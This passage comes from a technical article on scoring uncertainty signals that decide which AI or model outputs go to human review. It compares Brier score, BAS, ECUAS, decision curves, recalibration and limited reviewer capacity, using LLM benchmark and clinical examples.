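Another option is to weight the possible costs with a smooth distribution. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) builds these weights into the Brier score and splits the result into parts for calibration, discrimination and uncertainty. Flores and colleagues prefer an interval because doctors can name the lowest and highest reasonable thresholds more easily than the spread of a distribution.

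An analyst could also average net benefit over the interval. This gives higher thresholds more weight, because net benefit divides regret by 1 − c. Between 5 and 20 percent, 1 − c falls only from 0.95 to 0.80, so the two averages will usually agree. Over the full range they can differ greatly, because 1 − c approaches zero.

### A breast cancer example

The choice of interval can change which model looks best. Doctors can prescribe tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer, but guidelines disagree on how high a woman's risk should be before they do. An older standard is 1.66 percent, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends 3 percent, and researchers often use 2 percent.

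Flores and colleagues compared four models on data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium. Two were logistic regressions, one with breast density as a predictor and one without. The other two used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The researchers modified one of the XGBoost models to focus on a threshold of 2 percent during training.

| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss | Brier score, 1.66–3% only |
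|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, without density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 |
| Logistic, with density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost, modified for 2% | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.000545 |

The modified model has by far the worst Brier score and log loss, but within the plausible range it scores 18 percent better than the others. Flores and colleagues found that moderate changes to that range did not affect this result. As the plausible range widens towards the full range, the modified model falls to last place.

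The table leaves out the policy of giving tamoxifen to every woman. The formula gives that policy a bounded score of about 0.00061, assuming the published figures are totals over the interval rather than averages. The modified model is therefore better than treating everyone, but the other three models are worse. A decision curve would have shown this because it includes the default policies.

### BAS

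The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) averages the answer-or-abstain utility over all acceptance thresholds from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues designed it for LLMs whose output includes a confidence level for each answer.

Suppose a model states confidence s. Users whose threshold t is at most s accept the answer, and everyone else abstains and scores zero. If the answer is right, each user who accepts it earns one point, so the average over all users is s. If it is wrong, each user who accepts it loses t/(1 − t) points, and the average is

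−∫ t/(1 − t) dt, from t = 0 to t = s, which equals s + ln(1 − s)

BAS is the mean of these scores over all answers, so it is the area under the decision curve for accepting answers. The table shows the score at five levels of confidence, and the last column gives the average score if 80 percent of answers at that level are right.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average if 80% are right |
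|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.19 | 0.36 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.81 | 0.48 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | −1.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −3.62 | 0.07 |
| 0.9999 | 1.00 | −8.21 | −0.84 |

The average score is highest when the stated confidence s equals the true probability, 0.80. Wu and colleagues prove this for any true probability p below 1 by differentiating the expected score, s + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s), which has its only maximum at s = p. The table also shows that overstating confidence lowers the average more than understating it. Stating 99 percent lowers it by 0.41 points compared with stating the true figure, while stating 50 percent lowers it by 0.12.

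Wu and colleagues calculated BAS for twelve LLMs on three benchmarks: SimpleQA (short factual questions), MedQA (medical exam questions) and AIME (competition mathematics). All twelve scored between 0.39 and 0.76 on MedQA but below zero on SimpleQA. On SimpleQA, users with evenly spread thresholds would therefore have done better on average by ignoring the answers. The table gives the SimpleQA results for six of the models.

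| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AURC | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% | 0.527 | 0.60 | −0.48 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12.0% | 0.585 | 0.77 | −0.66 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 0.688 | 0.74 | −1.26 |
| Mistral Small | 10.9% | 0.826 | 0.89 | −1.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 0.681 | 0.75 | −2.97 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.9% | 0.842 | 0.89 | −3.86 |

Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium are almost equal in accuracy, ECE and AURC, but Llama's BAS is much lower. Both models were often overconfident, but Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence very close to 1. ECE hardly changes when a confidence rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, and AURC depends only on the order of the scores. Mistral Small and GPT-4o-mini show a similar contrast.

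The errors behind the gap between Llama and Mistral Medium can't have been very rare, although Wu and colleagues attribute such gaps to rare, highly overconfident errors. The gap is 1.71 points per question, or about 1,700 points over the 1,000 questions. A wrong answer loses at most 8.21 points, so losing 1,700 would take more than 200 wrong answers with the maximum penalty.

The loss has a maximum only because the researchers capped confidence at 0.9999. Without a cap, one wrong answer given with 100 percent confidence would make the whole score minus infinity. The maximum loss would have been 3.62 points with a cap of 0.99 and 12.8 points with a cap of 0.999999. BAS therefore depends heavily on this somewhat arbitrary choice when a model often claims to be certain.

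The way the researchers asked for confidence mattered too. When they asked Llama for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and used the most probable one, its BAS on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25, which is still worse than always abstaining. Its accuracy and AURC hardly changed. Recalibration also helped.

BAS is closely related to log loss. In terms of regret, BAS equals accuracy minus the integral of R(c)/c, which gives the most weight to users who think a missed error is much worse than a needless review. Log loss includes the same integral plus the integral of R(c)/(1 − c), which gives the most weight to users with the opposite preference.

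Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference between BAS and log loss with two answers, one right and one wrong. A model that states 0.999 confidence for both has the same log loss as one that states 0.001 for both, but the first has a BAS of −2.45 and the second a BAS of about zero, because almost nobody would accept its answers. In their tests, BAS and log loss were highly correlated, since the models were far more often overconfident than underconfident. BAS may therefore add little to log loss for current LLMs, although its zero point is easier to interpret.

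Wu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to high acceptance thresholds, in proportion to t or t². The scores changed, but DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3 and GPT-4o stayed in the same order on all three benchmarks.

### ECUAS

Estienne and colleagues propose a family of measures called ECUAS (expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems). They start from Chow's costs, where an accepted error costs 1 and a rejection costs γ, and take a weighted average over all values of γ. The weights are proportional to γ raised to the power n − 1, where n is a parameter. Lower scores are better.

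With n = 1, every γ has the same weight. A larger n gives more weight to users who find a rejection almost as bad as an error. They would accept nearly every answer, so at n = 128 the score is close to the plain error rate. Setting n = 0 gives the most weight to users who find an error far worse than a rejection. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 when a confident mistake could have severe consequences.

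Two members of the family turn out to be familiar measures. When there are many possible answers, as with generated text, the formulas give:

- ECUAS with n = 0 is 1 − BAS.
- ECUAS with n = 1 is the error rate plus the Brier score.

ECUAS includes the error rate because it scores the whole system. Even a perfect signal can only replace a wrong answer with a rejection, which is worse for the user than a right answer. A system can therefore improve its ECUAS by answering more questions correctly as well as by giving better confidence scores.

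The choice of n can reverse a ranking. Estienne and colleagues compared two image classifiers, VGG19 and the much smaller ResNet20, on a standard set of small photographs. They divided each classifier's score by the score of a system that ignores the image and always outputs the overall class frequencies, so lower is better. VGG19 made fewer mistakes but was overconfident. It scored better than ResNet20 at n = 1 (0.127 versus 0.141) but worse at n = 0 (0.312 versus 0.237).

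The same happens with LLMs. The table gives results for two Gemini models on the same 455 hand-marked questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The three signals are the probability of the whole answer, P(True) and stated confidence. The error rate differs slightly for stated confidence, presumably because asking for a percentage changed some of the answers.

| Model and signal | Error rate | AUROC | AURC | ECUAS, n = 0 | ECUAS, n = 1 |
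|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Lite, answer probability | 0.119 | 0.891 | 0.025 | 0.272 | 0.182 |
| Flash Lite, P(True) | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.026 | 0.573 | 0.205 |
| Flash Lite, stated confidence | 0.108 | 0.853 | 0.024 | 0.462 | 0.188 |
| Flash, answer probability | 0.064 | 0.855 | 0.015 | 0.213 | 0.121 |
| Flash, P(True) | 0.064 | 0.813 | 0.031 | 0.449 | 0.117 |
| Flash, stated confidence | 0.059 | 0.743 | 0.016 | 0.503 | 0.113 |

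For Flash Lite, the three signals are almost equal on AURC, but the answer probability is much better at n = 0. For Flash, the answer probability is also much better at n = 0, while stated confidence is slightly ahead at n = 1. That lead is only 0.008, equivalent to fewer than four errors in 455 questions, so it is weak evidence for stated confidence. The large differences at n = 0 are more informative, but they also depend on the confidence given to only about 29 wrong answers for Flash.

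ECUAS assumes that users treat the scores as probabilities and apply the threshold that follows from their costs. Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that ECUAS may not suit users who plan to find the best threshold by testing several on their own data.

### Measures that match a decision

Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, ask which measures can be read as averages over costs. They call a measure decision-aligned with a type of decision if it always ranks models by their average usefulness under some set of weights on costs. The weights can't depend on what the models predict.

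For yes-or-no decisions, the Brier score and log loss pass this test with the weights described above. Accuracy also passes, but it puts all its weight on c = 0.5, where both mistakes are equally bad. ECE and measures based on ranking fail.

The user decides on each output separately, so the gain or loss from changing one output's score does not depend on the scores of the other outputs. Any average of such gains must have this property, but expected calibration error (ECE) does not. Lowering the score of a right output can only help the user, yet it can make ECE better or worse. Suppose one right output and one wrong output are in the same band, so the band's error rate is 0.5, and the right output's score drops from 0.4 to 0.2. If the wrong output has a score of 0.6, ECE gets worse, because the average score moves from 0.5 to 0.4. If the wrong output has a score of 0.8, ECE gets better,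 because the average moves from 0.6 to 0.5.

AUROC fails for a similar reason. Raising a wrong output's score from 0.4 to 0.6 helps a user whose threshold is 0.5, but it improves AUROC only if some right output has a score between those two values.

Schneider and colleagues also criticize the measures that pass. They call the weights of log loss, the Brier score and accuracy "pathological", because log loss emphasizes cases where one kind of mistake is almost harmless, the Brier score favors no cost ratio over another, and accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally. That seems harsh on the Brier score, since a developer may have no idea who will use a signal. But in many applications everyone would agree that a missed error is worse than a needless review, and equal weights ignore this.

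As an alternative, Schneider and colleagues first choose the type of decision and a plausible distribution of costs, then average the model's usefulness over that distribution. They call the results prior-weighted utility metrics, which are decision-aligned by construction and also proper. Because each metric covers only one type of decision, they recommend reporting several.

The researchers tested the idea with ten classification models and ten regression models, on five datasets each. The new metrics agreed best with the models' usefulness, but this was to be expected, because the researchers measured usefulness on the same types of decision they had used to build the metrics.

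A case study on wind power is a tougher test. A wind farm operator sells electricity a day ahead and may have to pay a penalty if production differs from the bid, so it should bid only when the forecast is certain enough. The payoff depends on market prices that the metrics don't include. Schneider and colleagues ranked forecasting models by each metric and by payoff, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones.

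| Measure | Median tau | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| ECE | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| Area under the retention curve | −0.07 | −0.42 to 0.38 |
| Error detection | 0.07 | −0.38 to 0.56 |
| Prior-weighted utility, first version | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| Prior-weighted utility, second version | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |

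The two prior-weighted metrics have the highest medians, but the agreement is weak. Ten models form 45 pairs, and a tau of 0.16 means that the metric orders 26 of them correctly and 19 incorrectly. Both ranges include zero. It is clearer that a good log loss or ECE did not predict profit in this market.

Schneider and colleagues also tested their metrics on credit approval and peer-to-peer lending, again with real payoffs. They report that the metrics agreed reliably with the payoffs, even though some actual costs were far from the assumed ones. If this holds more widely, a rough guess about costs may be enough to rank models.

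### Choosing what to publish

The measures differ most in how they score a wrong answer given with almost complete confidence. The table shows how much one such answer can add to the score before averaging over all answers. The weights apply to R(c), so a threshold near 0 means that a missed error is much worse than a needless review.

| Measure | Review thresholds with the most weight | Largest cost of one error |
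|---|---|---|
| Brier score | All equal | 1 |
| Brier score bounded at 5–20% | Equal from 5 to 20%, none elsewhere | 1.75 |
| Log loss | Near 0 and near 1 | Unlimited |
| BAS, and ECUAS with n = 0 | Near 0 | Unlimited without a cap |
| ECUAS with n = 1 | All equal | 2 |
| Prior-weighted utility | Chosen by the analyst | Depends on the weights |

Whether a single error should be able to dominate the result depends on the users' acceptance thresholds. A company with a threshold between 0.80 and 0.95 would send the customer a wrong answer at a confidence of either 0.99 or 0.9999, and the harm would be the same. BAS deducts 3.6 points for the error at 0.99 and 8.2 for the one at 0.9999, so much of the gap between Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium could be irrelevant to this company. The gap would matter a great deal to a user with a threshold of 0.999, who would accept only the answer at 0.9999.

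If the developer can name a plausible range of thresholds, an average over that range is easier to defend than an average over all thresholds. If the curves cross within the range, the developer should also show the curves, along with those for reviewing everything and reviewing nothing.

Hoessly advises comparing Brier scores only within the same population, because even predictions that exactly match the true risks score differently when those risks differ. If every event has a true probability of 0.5, such predictions have an expected Brier score of 0.25, but if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected score is about 0.17. For the same reason, two LLMs can have different Brier scores even if both always state their true chance of being right.

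These averages and decision curves cover many possible costs, but only at the base rate of the test data. If the developer also publishes the sensitivity and false positive rate at each threshold, users can calculate the net benefit for their own error rate and costs.

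## Does the signal have to be a calibrated probability?

A signal has to be calibrated if the user compares it directly with a threshold worked out from costs, although calibration only matters near that threshold. If the user instead tries several cutoffs on labelled outputs and keeps the best one, the scores only have to rank the outputs well.

### Two ways to set the cutoff

Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 drafts are wrong, and a signal sorts the drafts into three groups. A calibrated version of the signal gives each group a score that matches its error rate. An overconfident version ranks the groups in the same order but gives probabilities of error that are far too low.

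| Drafts in group | Wrong drafts | Calibrated score | Overconfident score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 12 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 300 | 48 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Both versions have an AUROC of 0.81. The company flags every draft with a score of at least 0.05, its review threshold. With the calibrated scores it flags 400 drafts, 88 of them wrong, for a net benefit of 0.072. With the overconfident scores it flags only 100 drafts, 40 of them wrong, and the net benefit falls to 0.037. Reviewing every draft has a net benefit of 0.053, so the company would be better off doing that than using the overconfident scores.

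The company can also keep the overconfident scores and lower the cutoff to 0.03, which brings the net benefit back to 0.072. It finds that cutoff by trying each possible value on labelled drafts. The weight on false positives stays at 1/19 for every cutoff, unlike on a decision curve, because the company's costs haven't changed. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, recommend plotting net benefit against the cutoff with this weight fixed. The peak is the highest net benefit that recalibration could achieve without changing the order of the scores. They prove that a score calibrated at the threshold reaches this peak, however miscalibrated it is elsewhere.

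Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove that recalibrating the scores and moving the cutoff lead to the same decisions, as long as the error rate never falls as the score rises. If it does fall somewhere, recalibration still works but a single cutoff may not. They also give a formula for the loss. In units of net benefit, each output on the wrong side of the cutoff costs

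|actual error rate − p_t| / (1 − p_t)

In the example, the overconfident signal leaves 300 drafts with a 16 percent error rate unflagged. Each lowers total net benefit by an average of 0.11/0.95, or 0.116, and together they account for the whole drop of 0.035 per draft.

Tuning a cutoff instead of calibrating the scores doesn't save much labelling, since the company has to know how scores relate to error rates either way. Calibrated probabilities are also more flexible, because customers with different costs can each apply their own threshold, while a tuned cutoff suits only one set of costs and one base rate.

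### When miscalibration does harm

Comparing two error rates with the review threshold is enough to tell whether a signal is worse than having none. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, shows that using a signal beats reviewing nothing exactly when the error rate among flagged outputs exceeds the threshold. It beats reviewing everything exactly when the error rate among unflagged outputs is below the threshold. The overconfident signal fails the second check because 60 of the 900 unflagged drafts, or 6.7 percent, are wrong.

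Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, used simulations to find out when this happens. They generated 500,000 patients for each combination of discrimination and event rate, then distorted the predicted risks without changing their order, so AUROC stayed the same. Miscalibration always lowered net benefit, but it made a model worse than a default policy only in some cases:

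- The model underestimated risk, and the threshold was below the event rate.
- The model overestimated risk, and the threshold was above the event rate.

An overconfident AI system underestimates its own risk of error, so it is most likely to harm users whose review threshold is below the base rate. These include many users for whom a missed error is very serious. Scores that were too close to the average risk lowered net benefit but never did harm in this sense. Miscalibration also mattered less when the model discriminated well or the threshold was close to the base rate.

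Two prostate cancer risk calculators show both kinds of harm. *Prospective Multi-Institutional Study Evaluating the Performance of Prostate Cancer Risk Calculators* (2010) tested them on 2,130 men who had a biopsy, of whom 40.7 percent had cancer. The Sunnybrook calculator had an AUROC of 0.67, and one based on the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial (PCPT) had 0.61. Van Calster and Vickers report that Sunnybrook underestimated risk at thresholds below the event rate and PCPT overestimated it at thresholds above. Each was worse than a default policy over part of the range where it was miscalibrated.

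In a 2023 paper on confidence intervals, also titled *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and three colleagues point out that a doctor couldn't choose from the AUROCs and calibration results alone. Those results don't show whether Sunnybrook's better discrimination makes up for its miscalibration, or whether 0.61 is good enough. The decision curve showed that neither calculator was better than biopsying every man unless the threshold was above 30 percent, and few men would accept that much risk without a biopsy.

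Miscalibration may not be the main reason. At a 10 percent threshold, a calculator can spare men a biopsy only by identifying those whose risk is below 10 percent. When 41 percent of the men have cancer, a calculator with an AUROC of 0.67 may find very few such men, even if perfectly calibrated.

Miscalibration matters less when choosing between two signals that are miscalibrated in similar ways. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* found that poor calibration in some groups of patients lowered the models' net benefit but had little effect on the differences between similarly miscalibrated models. A developer could therefore pick the better of two similarly overconfident signals and still not know whether it is worth using.

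### What recalibration did for language models

Wu and colleagues recalibrated the stated confidence of five LLMs on SimpleQA. They used isotonic regression, which replaces each score with an observed accuracy and adjusts the results so that a higher score never gets a lower probability. They fitted it on 1,000 questions and tested it on another 1,000.

The table shows the effect on BAS, the average utility of answering or abstaining over all acceptance thresholds. The last column, calculated from each model's accuracy on the main benchmark, shows the BAS the model would get if its confidence in every answer equaled that accuracy.

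| Model | Accuracy | BAS before | BAS after | BAS with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 19.6% | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12.0% | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.9% | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

Recalibration raises Llama's score from −2.97 to 0.02. Always abstaining scores zero, so nearly all of the gain comes from no longer persuading users to accept wrong answers. A constant confidence of 0.194, which can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, scores 0.020. The recalibrated signal beats it by only 0.004, less than the margin of error of 0.007. A perfect signal would have scored 0.194.

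Isotonic regression cut Llama's ECE from 68.1 to 1.5 percent, but it couldn't make up for poor ranking because it never reverses the order of two scores. Before recalibration, Llama's area under the risk-coverage curve was 0.75, not much better than the 0.81 expected from a random order. A developer who looked only at calibration might miss this and think the problem was solved.

Recalibration is more useful when a signal already ranks well. Estienne and colleagues recalibrated the image classifier VGG19 on photographs in 100 categories, where its confidence had an AUROC of 0.87. Their cost measure with n = 0, which emphasizes users for whom an error is far worse than a rejection, fell from 0.97 to 0.50. A system that ignores the image would score 1, so the original confidences were almost worthless to those users. The area under the risk-coverage curve doesn't show this improvement, since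 it rose slightly, from 0.082 to 0.092.

### Higher calibration error, better deferral

A signal with a higher calibration error can still be better for deferral. In *Chinese Decision*, Yan and Guo (2026) tested three decision models, with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters, on a benchmark of 307,900 decisions in four subject areas. The last column of the table gives the net benefit, calculated from the published accuracies, of accepting the most confident 80 percent of answers at an acceptance threshold of 0.9.

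| Parameters | ECE, all decisions together | ECE, average of four subjects | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, most confident 80% | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 0.27% | 2.3% | 83.1% | 92.5% | 0.20 |
| 2 billion | 0.64% | 1.9% | 84.1% | 93.2% | 0.26 |
| 4 billion | 1.00% | 1.7% | 86.0% | 94.7% | 0.38 |

The largest model has the highest ECE over all decisions, but Yan and Guo conclude that it is the best of the three for threshold-based deferral. It makes fewer mistakes and ranks them better. Its area under the risk-coverage curve exceeds that of a perfect ranking by 1.48 percentage points, compared with 1.89 for the smallest model.

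This is good evidence that small differences in ECE shouldn't decide the choice. It doesn't show that a badly calibrated signal works with a threshold based on costs, because all three models are well calibrated by LLM standards and deferring the least confident 20 percent uses only the ranking.

The largest model isn't clearly the worst calibrated either. The ranking reverses when ECE is calculated for each subject and then averaged. The smallest model's overall ECE is low partly because its overconfidence on general questions offsets its underconfidence on medical and financial ones.

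Part of that pattern comes from the recalibration. Yan and Guo used temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by adjusting a single number, and fitted it on 1,993 labelled decisions. For the smallest model, this lowered overall ECE from 1.07 to 0.28 percent but raised it from 0.17 to 1.13 percent on medical questions and from 1.50 to 3.06 percent on financial ones. Yan and Guo recommend fitting a separate adjustment for each subject when the subject is known, and setting the deferral threshold with labelled data from the application.

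### Correcting for a different error rate

A signal that was calibrated on a benchmark will usually be miscalibrated in use if errors are rarer there. When only the base rate has changed, the correction is simple:

new odds of error = old odds of error × [π_new/(1 − π_new)] / [π_old/(1 − π_old)]

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an output is wrong, given its score, are the base-rate odds multiplied by how many times more common that score is among wrong outputs than among right ones. If that ratio stays the same when the base rate changes, only the base-rate odds need replacing.

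Suppose 30 percent of outputs are wrong on the benchmark and 1 percent in use, as in the earlier comparison of two signals. The overall odds of an error fall from 0.429 (0.30/0.70) to 0.0101 (0.01/0.99), so the company should multiply each score's odds by 0.0236. A score of 0.80 means odds of 4, which become 0.094, or a probability of 8.6 percent.

| Probability of error on the benchmark | Corrected probability in use |
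|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 0.50 | 0.023 |
| 0.80 | 0.086 |
| 0.90 | 0.175 |
| 0.95 | 0.309 |

A company with a review threshold of 0.10 should therefore flag only outputs with a benchmark score of about 0.83 or more. If it flagged every output with a score of 0.10 or more, it would review many that have less than a 1 percent chance of being wrong.

The correction assumes that wrong outputs have the same score distribution in use as on the benchmark, and that right outputs do too. This is most plausible when the developer changed the base rate deliberately. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts serious coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The researchers had added aneurysm cases to the training data because they were rare, and the model then predicted almost 19 times as many aneurysms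 as occurred. Multiplying all the predicted odds by one constant estimated from data made the predicted and observed totals match, but the model still overestimated the highest risks.

The assumption often fails when the outputs are different. Routine questions may be easier than benchmark questions, so right answers get lower uncertainty scores. The remaining errors may be ones the signal rarely catches, such as confident answers based on an outdated document. An update to the AI model can change the score distributions for both right and wrong answers.

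Van Calster and Vickers give a medical example where adjusting for the base rate alone would not have been enough. They developed a model at a Norwegian hospital to predict which men with testicular cancer had only benign tissue left after chemotherapy, and so did not need surgery. They then tested it on patients in Indiana, where the share with benign tissue was 27 percent instead of 52 percent. The predictions were also too extreme. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread out correctly, was 0.53. Adjusting for the base rate multiplies all the odds by the same number, which leaves the slope unchanged.

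The model was worse than a default policy at thresholds up to 0.15 and from 0.65 to 0.90. Recalibrating it with the full calibration curve eliminated this shortfall, but Van Calster and Vickers fitted and tested the curve on the same patients, which biases the result in favour of recalibration.

The model's AUROC also fell, from 0.85 to 0.77, though some of this drop probably came from testing the model on its own development data in Norway. AUROC depends only on how scores are distributed within each class, so a clear change in it is a warning that the simple correction won't work. An unchanged AUROC doesn't guarantee that the correction will work, since the scores of right and wrong outputs could both shift in the same direction.

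### Turning raw scores into probabilities

Some signals aren't probabilities. Entropy, which measures how widely a model's probability is spread over possible answers, can be greater than 1. It also doesn't determine the chance of error. A model that splits its probability evenly between two answers has an entropy of one bit. A model that gives one answer 83 percent and divides the rest equally among four others also has an entropy of about one bit, but its top answer is far more likely to be right. A probe's output usually lies between 0 and 1, but it may not equal the probability of error on a new task.

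To convert such scores, a developer labels a sample of outputs as right or wrong and fits a curve that relates the score to the error rate. The simplest choice is logistic regression:

log odds of error = a + b × score

If the fit gives a = −4 and b = 2 for entropy in bits, the chance that an output is wrong is 5 percent at an entropy of 0.5, 12 percent at 1, and 50 percent at 2. Isotonic regression can follow a more irregular relationship, but it needs more data to be reliable. The developer should then check the result on other labelled outputs, especially near the thresholds users are likely to have.

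Even a perfect conversion gives only the average error rate at each score. Suppose half the outputs with a converted score of 0.10 have a 2 percent chance of error and the other half have an 18 percent chance. A user with a threshold of 0.10 would ideally review only the riskier half, but can't tell the two halves apart from the score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this variation among outputs with the same score the grouping loss. They estimate how much worse it makes the user's decisions, to show when recalibration is enough and when the model needs further training. A developer can check for this variation by comparing error rates across topics at the same score.

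How much labelled data recalibration needs depends on the shape of the miscalibration. In simulations with a threshold of 30 percent, Mishra and colleagues measured net benefit as a share of the highest possible value. When a score overestimated every risk, logistic recalibration on 500 patients raised this share from 0.28 to 0.42, and using 10,000 patients barely raised it further. When a score underestimated risks near the threshold and overestimated them elsewhere, the same method raised the share only from 0.43 to 0.46, even with 10,000 patients. For that score, a version of the method that prioritizes net benefit at the threshold reached 0.46 with 500 patients and 0.50 with 5,000.

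Results for LLMs can make the task look easier than it is. With 50 labelled questions, Wu and colleagues got a BAS of about zero for GPT-oss-120B on SimpleQA, but that score requires little more than learning that the model is usually wrong. The BAS was −0.07 with 10 questions and −0.02 with 25, and using 1,000 brought no further improvement over 50.

The number of labels near the cutoff matters most. If 10 of 200 labelled outputs in that range are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5 percent, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. With 2,000 labels, the margin is about 1 point. When only 1 percent of all outputs are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten errors, and most of the labels will go to outputs that nobody would consider reviewing. The developer can learn more from the same number of labels by labelling more outputs with scores near the likely cutoff.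 This does not bias the estimated error rate at each score, as long as outputs are chosen only by score.

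## What changes when there are too few human reviewers?

When reviewers can check only a fixed number of outputs, a signal is useful only for the flagged errors they review. Ordinary net benefit counts every flagged error as caught, including those nobody has time to review, so it can overstate a signal's value.

### Realized net benefit

Net benefit treats cases as independent. Under this assumption, whether a patient should get an intensive care bed depends on that patient's risk and the threshold, not on how many others need a bed. But if there are more patients above the threshold than beds, admitting one means turning away another.

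*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models in the presence of resource constraints* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) defines realized net benefit as the net benefit a model can achieve when resources are limited. Its four case studies use a hypothetical model for admission to intensive care. An absolute constraint, such as having only three beds, reduces the realized net benefit. A hospital can overcome a relative constraint by using other resources, for example by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk. This recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false positive carries a higher penalty.

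Suppose six patients have risks above a hospital's admission threshold of 20 percent on the same day. The hospital requires a risk of at least 50 percent for a converted bed, because using one may delay an operation. The table gives the expected net benefit of admitting each patient, in units of one correctly admitted patient.

| Risk | Ordinary bed | Converted bed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.750 | 0.60 |
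| 70% | 0.625 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.500 | 0.20 |
| 55% | 0.438 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.125 | −0.40 |
| 25% | 0.063 | −0.50 |

With ordinary beds for all six patients, the total is 2.5. With three beds, it is 1.88 if the hospital admits the patients at highest risk, but averages 1.25 if it admits whoever arrives first. Converting a surgical bed for the fourth patient adds 0.10, but converting one for the fifth or sixth would lower the total.

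### Advance care planning at Stanford

*A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (Jung, Kashyap and colleagues, 2020) simulated several limits of this kind at Stanford Hospital. The model estimates a new patient's risk of dying within 12 months. A high estimate prompts advance care planning, in which staff discuss what treatment a seriously ill patient would want. An experienced nurse reviewed the records of 178 patients and judged which of them were suitable for such a conversation. The model's AUROC against those judgements was 0.86.

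The researchers measured benefit by the cost of care in the six months after discharge. They estimated that a conversation with a suitable patient saves about $8,500 and one with an unsuitable patient wastes about $3,300, which implies a threshold of about 28 percent. They simulated 5,000 days of admissions and compared each scenario with a best case in which staff complete every conversation the model prompts.

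| Scenario | Share of best-case benefit |
|---|---|
| Staff can help one suitable patient a day | Just under 50% |
| A conversation takes two days to complete, on average | About 75% |
| A conversation takes four days, on average | 62.5% |
| Three suitable patients a day, two days each, 10% of patients decline | About 65% |
| The same, and an outpatient clinic reaches half of the missed patients | 76% |
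| The same, and the clinic reaches all of them | 90.5% |

Fifty-seven percent of hospital stays last three days or less, so many patients go home before staff can finish their work. Adding an outpatient clinic that reached half of the missed patients produced more benefit than adding capacity for one more inpatient a day, whatever the starting capacity.

The simulation probably understates the effect of limited capacity. Jung and colleagues applied the daily limit only to suitable patients, so conversations with unsuitable patients did not count toward it. In practice, staff can't tell the two groups apart beforehand, and false alarms take up their time too.

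### An example with 150 reviews

When people can review only a few outputs, false alarms can take up most of their reviews. Of the two yes-or-no signals compared earlier, signal A catches more errors than signal B but raises far more false alarms. Suppose a company has 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and its employees can review 150. Each signal flags more than 150 outputs, so the employees choose which flagged outputs to review at random. The review threshold is 0.1, as before.

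| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged | 2,060 | 248 |
| Errors among them | 80 | 50 |
| Errors found in 150 reviews | 6 | 30 |
| Net benefit per 10,000 outputs, unlimited reviews | −140 | 28 |
| Realized net benefit per 10,000 outputs | −10 | 17 |

Signal A flags more errors than B, but employees find only a fifth as many errors with it because only 3.9 percent of its flags are correct, compared with 20 percent of B's. A's realized net benefit is closer to zero than its ordinary net benefit only because employees don't have time to review all of its false flags.

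When cases are picked for review at random, the number of errors found rises linearly with the number of reviews. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) notes the same pattern for yes-or-no review priorities.

A graded score lets the employees start with the most doubtful outputs. Suppose A's flags come from a score with four levels:

| Score | Outputs | Errors | Error rate | Errors found, from the top |
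|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 50 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| High | 100 | 20 | 20% | 45 |
| Medium | 100 | 12 | 12% | 57 |
| Low | 1,810 | 23 | 1.3% | 80 |

The 150 reviews now cover the top two levels and find 45 errors instead of six. Realized net benefit rises from −10 to 33, almost twice what B achieves when its flagged cases are picked for review at random. B would be better only if it also had a graded score that placed more than 45 of its 50 flagged errors in the first 150 positions. A developer who supplies only yes-or-no flags omits the information needed for this comparison.

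### Precision among the top K

If employees always review the K most doubtful of n outputs and find TP errors, then

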